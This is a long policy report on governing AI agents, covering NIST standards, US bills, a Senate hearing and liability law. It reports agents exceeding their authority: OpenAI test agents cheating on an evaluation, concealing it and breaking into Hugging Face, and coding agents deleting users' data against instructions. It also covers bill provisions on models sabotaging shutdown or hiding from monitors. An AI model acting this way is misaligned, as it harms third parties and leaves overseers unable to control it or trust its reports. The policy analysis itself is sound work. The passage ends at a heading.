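In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote technical standards for agents. NIST does not regulate companies, and most private companies can ignore its guidance unless a contract or another rule requires them to follow it. In a NIST concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, also from February, Booth and colleagues propose a project in which NIST and technology companies would build a working example from commercial products and then publish a guide to it.

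They want to adapt standards that companies already use for employees and ordinary software. The paper names six, which could each do a different job for the shoe shop's refund agent:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools and data | Lets the agent call the order and payment systems |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that grant access | Gives the agent a token for refunds only |
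| OpenID Connect | Passes on information about who has logged in | Identifies the customer or supervisor |
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs a cryptographic identity | Proves that a request comes from the shop's agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removes the agent's accounts when the shop retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from facts about the user, the data and the situation | Blocks refunds more than 30 days after delivery |

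If existing standards are adapted for agents, a payment company that already accepts OAuth tokens would not have to build a new system for each customer's agent, and security staff already know how these standards fail. But the standards work best when somebody can specify in advance what a person or program will need. IMDA likewise criticizes current systems because they usually fix permissions beforehand, although an agent's needs can change during a task.

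Booth and colleagues pose much of this problem as questions. They ask how to apply least privilege and whether an agent's permissions should change when it gets a new tool. They also ask about combined information. An employee might be allowed to see a shop's staff rota and its hourly sales, but not how much each colleague sells. An agent that can read both could work out each colleague's sales, and a system that checks each source separately would not detect this.

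NIST's first project would focus on agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over them. It would not cover agents from untrusted outside sources, and NIST might leave public-facing agents for later.

#### Delegation through several agents

The paper also raises the question of how to handle an agent that acts on somebody's behalf, and how to connect its actions to the person who authorised them. This becomes harder with each additional agent, for example when the refund agent asks a second agent to find a missing parcel and that agent contacts a third at the courier company.

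If the refund agent passed its own token to the second agent, the second agent could pay refunds even though it only needs to read tracking data, and the payment system could not tell the two apart. IMDA advises that authorisations should not be transferable, which rules this out, but it does not offer an alternative.

The shop could instead issue a new token that lets the second agent do nothing except read tracking data for this parcel. That protects the shop's money. The courier still has to decide whether to trust a token that another company issued, and whether the customer's request started the chain. If the token names only the second agent, the courier's log will not show who asked for the information or why.

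Permission can also be hard to revoke. If the supervisor withdraws the refund agent's permission, the second agent's token may remain valid until it expires. To stop the whole task, the shop needs a record of every token derived from the original token, including any that the courier's agent has passed on. Short expiry times limit the damage but can interrupt legitimate work.

Booth and colleagues mention standards that could help, including one that supports delegation directly, but they do not propose a complete solution. They leave out untrusted outside agents, which makes the first project more manageable but postpones the case in which two companies' agents have to deal with each other without a shared identity system.

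#### What has NIST published since?

According to the paper, NIST could use public comments to write a project description, then invite companies to take part, and finally produce the practical guide. There is no public sign that NIST had published the guide by December 2026. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has asked for information about securing agents, which it will use for broader guidelines. A bill in Congress would direct NIST to write standards for agents.

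### The refund agent under each framework

The three documents differ greatly in how they treat the shoe shop's €100 limit and supervisor approval for larger refunds, partly because only Singapore's was written as advice that a company could apply straight away.

| Question | Singapore | China | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission? | The company or user, within the limits of their own authority | The user; regulators also decide which uses to allow in sensitive sectors | The organisation; the paper asks how systems should record and enforce its decision |
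| Which actions need a person? | High-stakes, irreversible and unusual ones, and any the user adds | Those reserved to the user or needing authorisation, with no list yet | No list; the paper asks how to link an approval to a person |
| Can permission end during a task? | Yes, by stopping the agent and revoking its credentials | The user has the final say, but there is no procedure | The paper asks how to revoke an agent's keys |
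| What is logged? | Actions, tool calls and delegations, in logs that nobody can delete | Traceable records for important uses, still at an exploratory stage | The paper asks how to record actions and intent so that nobody can alter them |
| Who answers for the result? | The organisation that deploys the agent and its human overseers | Platform rules and user agreements should define responsibilities | The paper seeks a link from each action to a user, but sets no liability rule |

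**Granting permission.** Under Singapore's framework, the head of customer service can set the €100 limit if they are authorized to approve such refunds. The shop should give the agent its own identity and record who set the limit.

China's Opinions encourage the use of agents for after-sales service, which includes the refund agent. It would probably belong in the low-risk group, in which the shop or its supplier assesses the agent. The Opinions give the "user" the right to a final decision but do not define the term. The more sensible reading is that the user is whoever the agent acts for, which here is the shop, so the agent must stay within the shop's €100 limit. If the user were the customer, the right could not apply literally, because customers would then approve their own refunds.

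NIST's paper would help the shop choose a technical method, such as an OAuth token limited to refunds. But the shop's agent might not be part of the first project, because it deals with the public. If a customer sent a personal AI agent to request the refund, the shop would also face the problem of outside agents, which NIST has put off.

All three frameworks let the shop set the €100 threshold for refund approval. The shop's rule matches an arrangement IMDA describes, in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. IMDA also lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, which could suggest that every refund needs it. Under the shop's rule, the €240 refund would go to the supervisor with a short explanation of the risk.

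In China, the €240 refund fits the class of decisions that need authorisation. The €60 refund could belong to the same class, because the shop authorised it in advance, or to the class of decisions that the agent makes by itself. Which class it belongs to makes little difference as long as the payment system enforces the limit. It would matter more if a later rule required the shop to ask somebody each time for decisions that need authorisation.

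IMDA recommends automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, such as using the same tool too many times in a short period. If a shop's agent starts issuing thirty refunds to one card, a serious alert can halt it until a person has looked at it. The supervisor should also be able to revoke the agent's credential. Neither of IMDA's documents explains how to cancel actions the agent has already sent, so if twelve of the refunds were already waiting at the payment company, the shop would have to arrange a second check at the moment of payment.

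The Chinese text supports the supervisor's right to overrule the agent and calls for tools that can block it, but gives the shop no procedure to follow. NIST is considering standards that could make it possible to remove an agent's identity from several systems at once. Removing the identity would stop new requests, though a payment system might still process refunds already in its queue.

To reconstruct what happened, an investigator could use the logs that IMDA recommends, which would show each refund, the customer's request, the tool the agent called and any approval. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so the shop should not treat the agent's own explanation as proof of why the refunds went to that card.

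Booth and colleagues ask how an agent could record its intent as well as its actions. A useful record would contain the task the shop assigned and the permission in force at the time, because the shop can check both independently. In China, the proposal for verifiable records applies to important uses, which might not include a small shop's refunds. Chinese data protection law could still require the shop to keep customers' records secure.

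If the shop's agent mistakenly sends €5,000 to a stranger, the shop is accountable under Singapore's framework, even if another company built the agent. Following IMDA's advice about contracts would help the shop recover the money from that supplier, but the framework gives it no right to compensation. China's Opinions encourage platforms and service providers to set out their responsibilities in user agreements, though a supplier could write its agreement in its own favour. NIST's standards could help establish which agent made the payment and on whose authority, but a court would still have to decide who bears the loss.

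## What have United States lawmakers proposed since OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would let the government order a model's shutdown, set standards for tracking agents inside organisations, and put government evaluators inside AI companies. A slightly older draft by Senator Mark Warner covers how a person authorises an agent to use online services. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The largest American developers are subject to a few state laws and have made voluntary commitments to the White House.

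Some of the proposals concern an agent's permissions. Others would regulate how capable a model a company may build or release, or who can switch it off, regardless of what access its users have given it.

### The breach

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation. The best public figures on its scale come from Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, who testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

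The 700 agents were about 7% of those OpenAI launched. That figure is not comparable with the violation rates in laboratory tests, because those tests count separate runs and these agents worked together. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to conceal the cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort.

At Replit and PocketOS, agents damaged data belonging to the people they were working for. The agents in the evaluation worked for OpenAI, which could not give them authority over Hugging Face's systems because it had none itself. Hugging Face had not chosen to use these agents and had no say in their instructions or limits.

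Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on July 23 that OpenAI had disclosed the breach, an "unprecedented" cyber incident, a few days earlier. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on the congressman's website, says two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose users reported deleted files that same month. OpenAI has acknowledged that the breach was serious but rejects a lawsuit over it.

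By early September, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) had reported further testing incidents from the previous two months in which agents had taken unauthorised actions. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told the September hearing that policymakers do not know the full scale of such incidents because many may never become public.

### What already applied to developers

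When the breach happened, California was the only one of three states with an AI incident-reporting law in force. Its Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models ("frontier models") to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage their models' dangerous abilities. The law protects employees who report problems.

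New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

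Under these laws, an agent can exceed its permission without causing a reportable incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the research group Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception seems the more likely ground for the Hugging Face breach, because the agents tried to hide their cheating and nobody has reported an injury. Deletions like the one at PocketOS are probably too small for laws written with catastrophic risk in mind.

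The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Missing a deadline would not be illegal, though a company may be embarrassed to break a public promise to the president.

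### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns a model's power, in the House of Representatives on July 23. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the Department of Commerce's use of export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

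The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer a covered AI system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and that earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that builds such a model into its own product can also qualify, so the bill might apply to a large company that sells coding agents built on another company's model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

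Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any of the following "covered incidents" within 15 days:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
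- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for unintended conduct. One of its examples of loss of control is a system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. Replit's agent changed a live database during a freeze. If a business database counts as high-stakes, a similar mistake by a covered company's agent could be reportable even if the customer recovered all the data.

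The bill is much narrower about tests, excluding anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Lieu and Moran could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs by the time they reached another company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The text has a drafting date of July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced, which may be why the exclusion fits the breach so badly.

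#### Shutdown orders

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, with measures ranging from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to switching it off completely.

The Secretary could use this power only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, so it is narrower than the power Lieu's office describes, which extends to any system that can cause catastrophic harm. In the Anthropic case, the government was concerned about what the models could do, and an ability to hack is not on the list of incidents. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem, but it would not have authorised that shutdown unless a covered incident had also occurred.

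A company that receives an order would have to carry it out, tell users as far as practicable, and preserve its operating data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The department would then verify compliance, such as through an audit or on-site inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

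Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order. At the higher rate, a company with the qualifying minimum of $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. Minor violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

#### What a shutdown would leave in place

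A shutdown order takes the model offline but doesn't change the agent's permissions. If the government shut down the model behind the shoe shop's refund agent, the agent couldn't plan any more refunds, but its credential would stay valid, and queued refunds would go through unless somebody cancelled them. Every other customer would also lose the model, including those whose agents were working properly. The power to suspend a single account would avoid much of this disruption, as would moving customers to an earlier version, which the bill also mentions.

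A developer also can't switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make model weights available.

The public would learn little from the bill's incident reports about how often agents exceed their authority. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. After a shutdown order, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident, but the bill does not require anyone to regularly publish the number or type of incidents.

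### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns the identity and permissions of AI agents inside organisations. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to September 9 and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for it.

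The bill would direct NIST, which is already asking how to identify and authorise agents, to write national standards within a year of enactment. The standards would advise organisations on how to:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems, in a form that software can read
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the vendor's word
- monitor agents as they run, and detect data theft, malicious instructions and actions outside approved limits
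- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time
- keep logs of what agents do that nobody can secretly alter

Many companies in Cequence's survey had no reliable list of their agents, so the inventory would fill a gap. An organisation can't revoke the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. But a list of agents may not show everything they can reach. PocketOS knew it was using Cursor's agent, and an inventory would have alerted the company to the Railway token only if it had listed the credentials the agent could reach.

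Sabin explains that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, with pressure on companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Most businesses could therefore ignore the standards, even though Gottheimer's office says the bill would "ensure" that businesses can see and stop dangerous agents. Federal agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The bill could still influence a large part of the market, because a supplier that adds revocation and logging for the government can sell the same product to everybody else.

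The security company Palo Alto Networks supports the bill, as do GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell domain name services. Infoblox's chief legal officer praised the bill for promoting discovery standards built on the domain name system. These companies know the technical problem well, but they also stand to gain from standards that favour what they sell. NIST would have to make sure other methods could meet the standards too.

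### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Warner's draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), deals more directly with permission than the other proposals do. It would give users of large online platforms, those with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, a right to appoint an agent to act for them. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, circulated the draft in June 2026, before the breach. Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services.

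The draft calls the appointed software a custodial user agent. A user must expressly authorise it to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It could then buy things, manage posts and change account settings on the same terms as the user, with no greater access. The platform would have to provide an interface for such agents and could not unreasonably deny them access. These requirements would increase the number of systems that agents can reach.

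Suppose a woman authorises an agent to reorder household goods from a large online shop for up to $50 a month. The draft prohibits the agent from acting against her directions, for example by buying a $400 television. The agent must also keep real-time records that she can ask to see. The draft requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to establish an easy way for her to withdraw the agent's authority that promptly informs the platform, in this case the shop.

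Warner's rule would let an agent pass a user's authority to another company's agent only if the user gave express and specific permission for each transfer. The user could later withdraw that permission, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. Singapore's framework, by contrast, advises against such transfers. Users might come to approve requests under Warner's rule as automatically as they approve Claude Code's. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to a second agent operated by the same provider.

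#### Registration and enforcement

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an independent certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent might operate for months before anybody checked it. The FTC could remove providers from the register if they or their agents broke the rules.

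A platform could set security standards for agents, but only as far as reasonably necessary. If it refused an agent, it would have to explain the refusal to the provider and report it to the FTC. The provider would have 14 days, a provisional figure, to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. These rules balance platforms' interest in keeping out dangerous software against the risk that they use security as an excuse to block competitors.

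The FTC would enforce the law and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Providers could not use their terms of service to avoid their duties. But they would be responsible for a pattern of violations by an agent, so they might not be held responsible for a single mistaken purchase.

The draft is less convincing for people who run their own agents, because it treats them as the agents' providers. If Summer Yue's mailbox was on a large platform and her OpenClaw agent used the platform's interface for agents, she would have had to register with the FTC before connecting it. As the provider, she would also have been responsible for the agent's compliance when it deleted emails against her instructions.

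The draft also offers little to people other than the user. Even if the gym booking system had been large enough to qualify, the agent's duties would have been mainly to the user, not to the customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

Most business agents would be outside the draft bill. The shoe shop's refund agent acts for the shop on the shop's own systems, so nobody would have to register it or limit its credential. But the bill would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable credentials and for cancelling them in real time. If payment companies adopted those standards, the shop could use them too.

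### The SAFE AI Act and the other frontier bills

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act mainly concerns how powerful a model is and how its developer behaves. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the act on November 19. The full discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

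*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks and report incidents. The bill includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

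*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them to customers or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal deployment matters because a model can do harm before any customer has it, though even this check might come too late if a developer's own tests cause the harm.

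The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, require limits on how fast a developer's models improve and a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The oversight provision resembles Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but it applies to the development of powerful models rather than to particular high-risk uses. Neither provision limits which databases a customer's coding agent may change.

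Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, though the emergency power would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. But CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU has had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because standards were late. Incident reports need less preparation, so requiring them sooner would address part of the criticism.

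Two other frontier AI bills rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, whereas SAFE would have the government do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

#### Should federal law replace state law?

The proposals' treatment of the states has also changed. In June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would override some state laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that it would establish CAISI in law. The original FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would have created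 a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte argued that different state rules would undermine innovation.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills would instead leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". If one of these three bills passed, developers might still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and undergo the Illinois audits. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

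### The Senate hearing of September 30

The hearing where Painter testified was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing, which was held by a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. He and several witnesses discussed whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

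Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued for acting before a worse incident. He called recent agent incidents "warning shots" and said that models' capabilities are improving faster than the tools to monitor them. Researchers had already observed an OpenAI model writing reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn acknowledged that there was no reliable technical solution to this. He recommended independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and preserving people's ability to inspect a model's reasoning.

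His recommendations are closer to SAFE than to the Stop Rogue AI Act because they address how companies develop models. The same is true of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's warning that companies could put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less direct human supervision.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described a more ordinary danger, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well. A person directed the attack, so a rule that confines agents to what their principals authorise would not have stopped it.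 The attack is better evidence for funding basic security and for the clearer federal contact point that Gaudette also requested.

#### Would stricter rules help China?

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing development might reduce the danger from AI but could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, supported stronger safeguards but opposed a pause, because she did not expect China to pause too.

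Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let uncontrolled agents loose in its economy. China's policy on agents partly supports his view, since it includes plans for stricter control in sensitive sectors. But the policy covers how people use agents and does not limit how powerful China's models may become, which was the main worry of Peters and Ernst.

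Competition with China is therefore a weaker objection to permission rules than to limits on models. An American company can keep an inventory of its agents, or let customers revoke the agents' access, and still train more capable models at the same speed. SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities could slow that work directly, and blocking a release would delay it. Some supporters of the Kill Switch Act expect safeguards to help American companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those who cannot. This is plausible when the customers are banks or hospitals, but Beall offers no evidence that the gain outweighs the costs.

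### The administration's preference for light regulation

The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies before the breach, and its public position had changed little by September. Sabin reports that American officials urged the G20, a group of large economies, to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could reduce profits. The accord later that month fits this preference because it secures commitments on auditors and internal controls without legislation.

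The administration has nevertheless intervened forcefully in individual cases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. They returned on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. An executive order in June had called for voluntary government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result licensing in practice.

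Hashim and colleagues likewise see the MONITOR Act as a way to formalise what the administration already does. A statute could give companies published criteria and a way to appeal, which informal requests do not. The administration would also find a statute harder to relax, which may be one reason it prefers voluntary commitments.

### Where the bills stand

No proposal had reached a floor vote by mid-September, though several had support from both parties. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had come before the full House. In the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A few days earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had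 called the bill under negotiation in the Senate the most likely route to a law that year, but reported that senators disagreed over how far it should go.

| Proposal | Main concern | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model's power: the ability to shut it down | House bill, introduced July 23 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Permissions: which agents an organisation has and what they may do | House bill, introduced September 9 |
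| AI AGENT Act | Permissions: how consumers grant and withdraw authority | Senate discussion draft from June |
| SAFE AI Act | A model's power: testing, release and the pace of development | House discussion draft, released December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | A model's power: approval before release | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A model's power: independent evaluation and transparency | House bill |

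Nobody had reported a floor vote on any of these six by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. To revive a bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The New York and Illinois laws will already be in force.

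## Who is liable when an agent acts without permission?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and has no money of its own. People who suffer a loss must instead claim against a company or person, such as the model's developer, the agent's seller or the customer using it. American law offers several ways to do this, but they work worst when the loss is purely financial, or when everybody took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm. Two proposals in Congress would change that. California has already abolished one possible defence, and a new EU law on defective products applies from December 9, 2026.

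### Why it is hard to say who is responsible

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. No such rule clearly covers AI agents. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a victim usually has to show that a person or company did something wrong. A company cannot avoid liability just by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

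Several companies may each have controlled part of what happened. After the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and Jer Crane could each argue that one of the others should have prevented the loss. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts do not know whether a model's developer or its business customer is responsible. A court can often divide the damages, but first it has to establish what each party contributed.

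OpenAI both developed and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there is less liability to divide between developer and operator. Intent is the harder question.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. At the Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach. He said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

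The real case is harder to prosecute, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, and was aware at the time of the facts that made the access unauthorised. No person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

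Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, was more optimistic. He argued that only the first company this happened to could claim not to have known what its agents might do. His argument is persuasive about the general danger, but a company can know that its agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. The argument fits negligence better, because negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen.

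Victims can also sue for damages under the CFAA. They can recover business costs, such as the cost of restoring data, and revenue lost while a service is down. But they have to prove the same kind of violation that a prosecutor would have to prove, and the Act bars suits over the negligent design of software.

If an agent deletes its own user's database, it is doubtful that its access was even unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer that connects an agent to its database has likewise given it access. There is a stronger argument that PocketOS's agent lacked authorisation, because it used a token that it found in an unrelated file, but no person intended the deletion.

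### Civil claims in two cases

Other claims do not require criminal intent. Two cases, modelled on PocketOS and Hugging Face, show where these claims can succeed. In one, a coding agent deletes the live database of the company using it. In the other, an agent enters the computers of a company with no connection to the agent's developer or user. Both companies lose money and working time, but nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks.

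#### Contract

The company that lost its database has contracts with its hosting provider and the agent's seller. To recover damages under either contract, it has to prove that the other party broke a promise, but not that anybody was careless. But sellers and providers tend to promise little in software contracts, which commonly exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees for a recent period. If the company pays $200 a month for the agent, loses $60,000, and has a contract that limits damages to 12 months' fees, it could recover at most $2,400, or 4% of its loss.

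The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS had contracts with PocketOS, not with Cursor or Anthropic. If PocketOS owed them compensation, it might have to pay more than it could recover from its own suppliers.

When an agent acts on a third party's system without permission, the system's owner has no contract with anyone involved, so it cannot sue for breach of contract. Contracts matter only if a company that has paid the owner tries to recover the money from a supplier.

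#### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so, and harm caused by that failure. PocketOS could argue that Railway, which hosted its deleted database, should have foreseen the accident. Railway would have trouble denying this, because another customer had reported a similar deletion eleven days earlier. Railway could answer that Crane was careless too, which in most American states could reduce the damages or defeat the claim.

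The economic-loss rule is a bigger obstacle. In many states, a victim cannot recover a purely financial loss by suing for negligence, especially from a company it has a contract with. The courts want the parties to settle such risks in the contract. The rule may not apply if deleted data counts as damaged property, but American courts have disagreed about whether it does.

Negligence is a better fit for a third party, who had no chance to negotiate terms. A court would ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable given what it knew its agents could do. After the Hugging Face breach, a developer can hardly call a similar one unforeseeable. The third party must still prove that the developer owed it a duty. The economic-loss rule can limit recovery here too, because most of the cost of an intrusion is staff time and replacement credentials rather than physical damage.

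#### Product liability

The manufacturer of a defective product can be liable to anybody it injures, including a bystander, and the victim often does not have to prove carelessness. American courts disagree on whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill described in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Hawley's office, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products.

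That would not automatically help either victim. Product liability traditionally covers injury and property damage, so a company that has lost only data or working time may get nothing. The stranger may also have no claim if the agent escaped from a test, because product liability normally applies to companies that sell or supply a product. OpenAI's tests, for example, included an internal research model that it had not put on the market.

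#### Unfair-practices law

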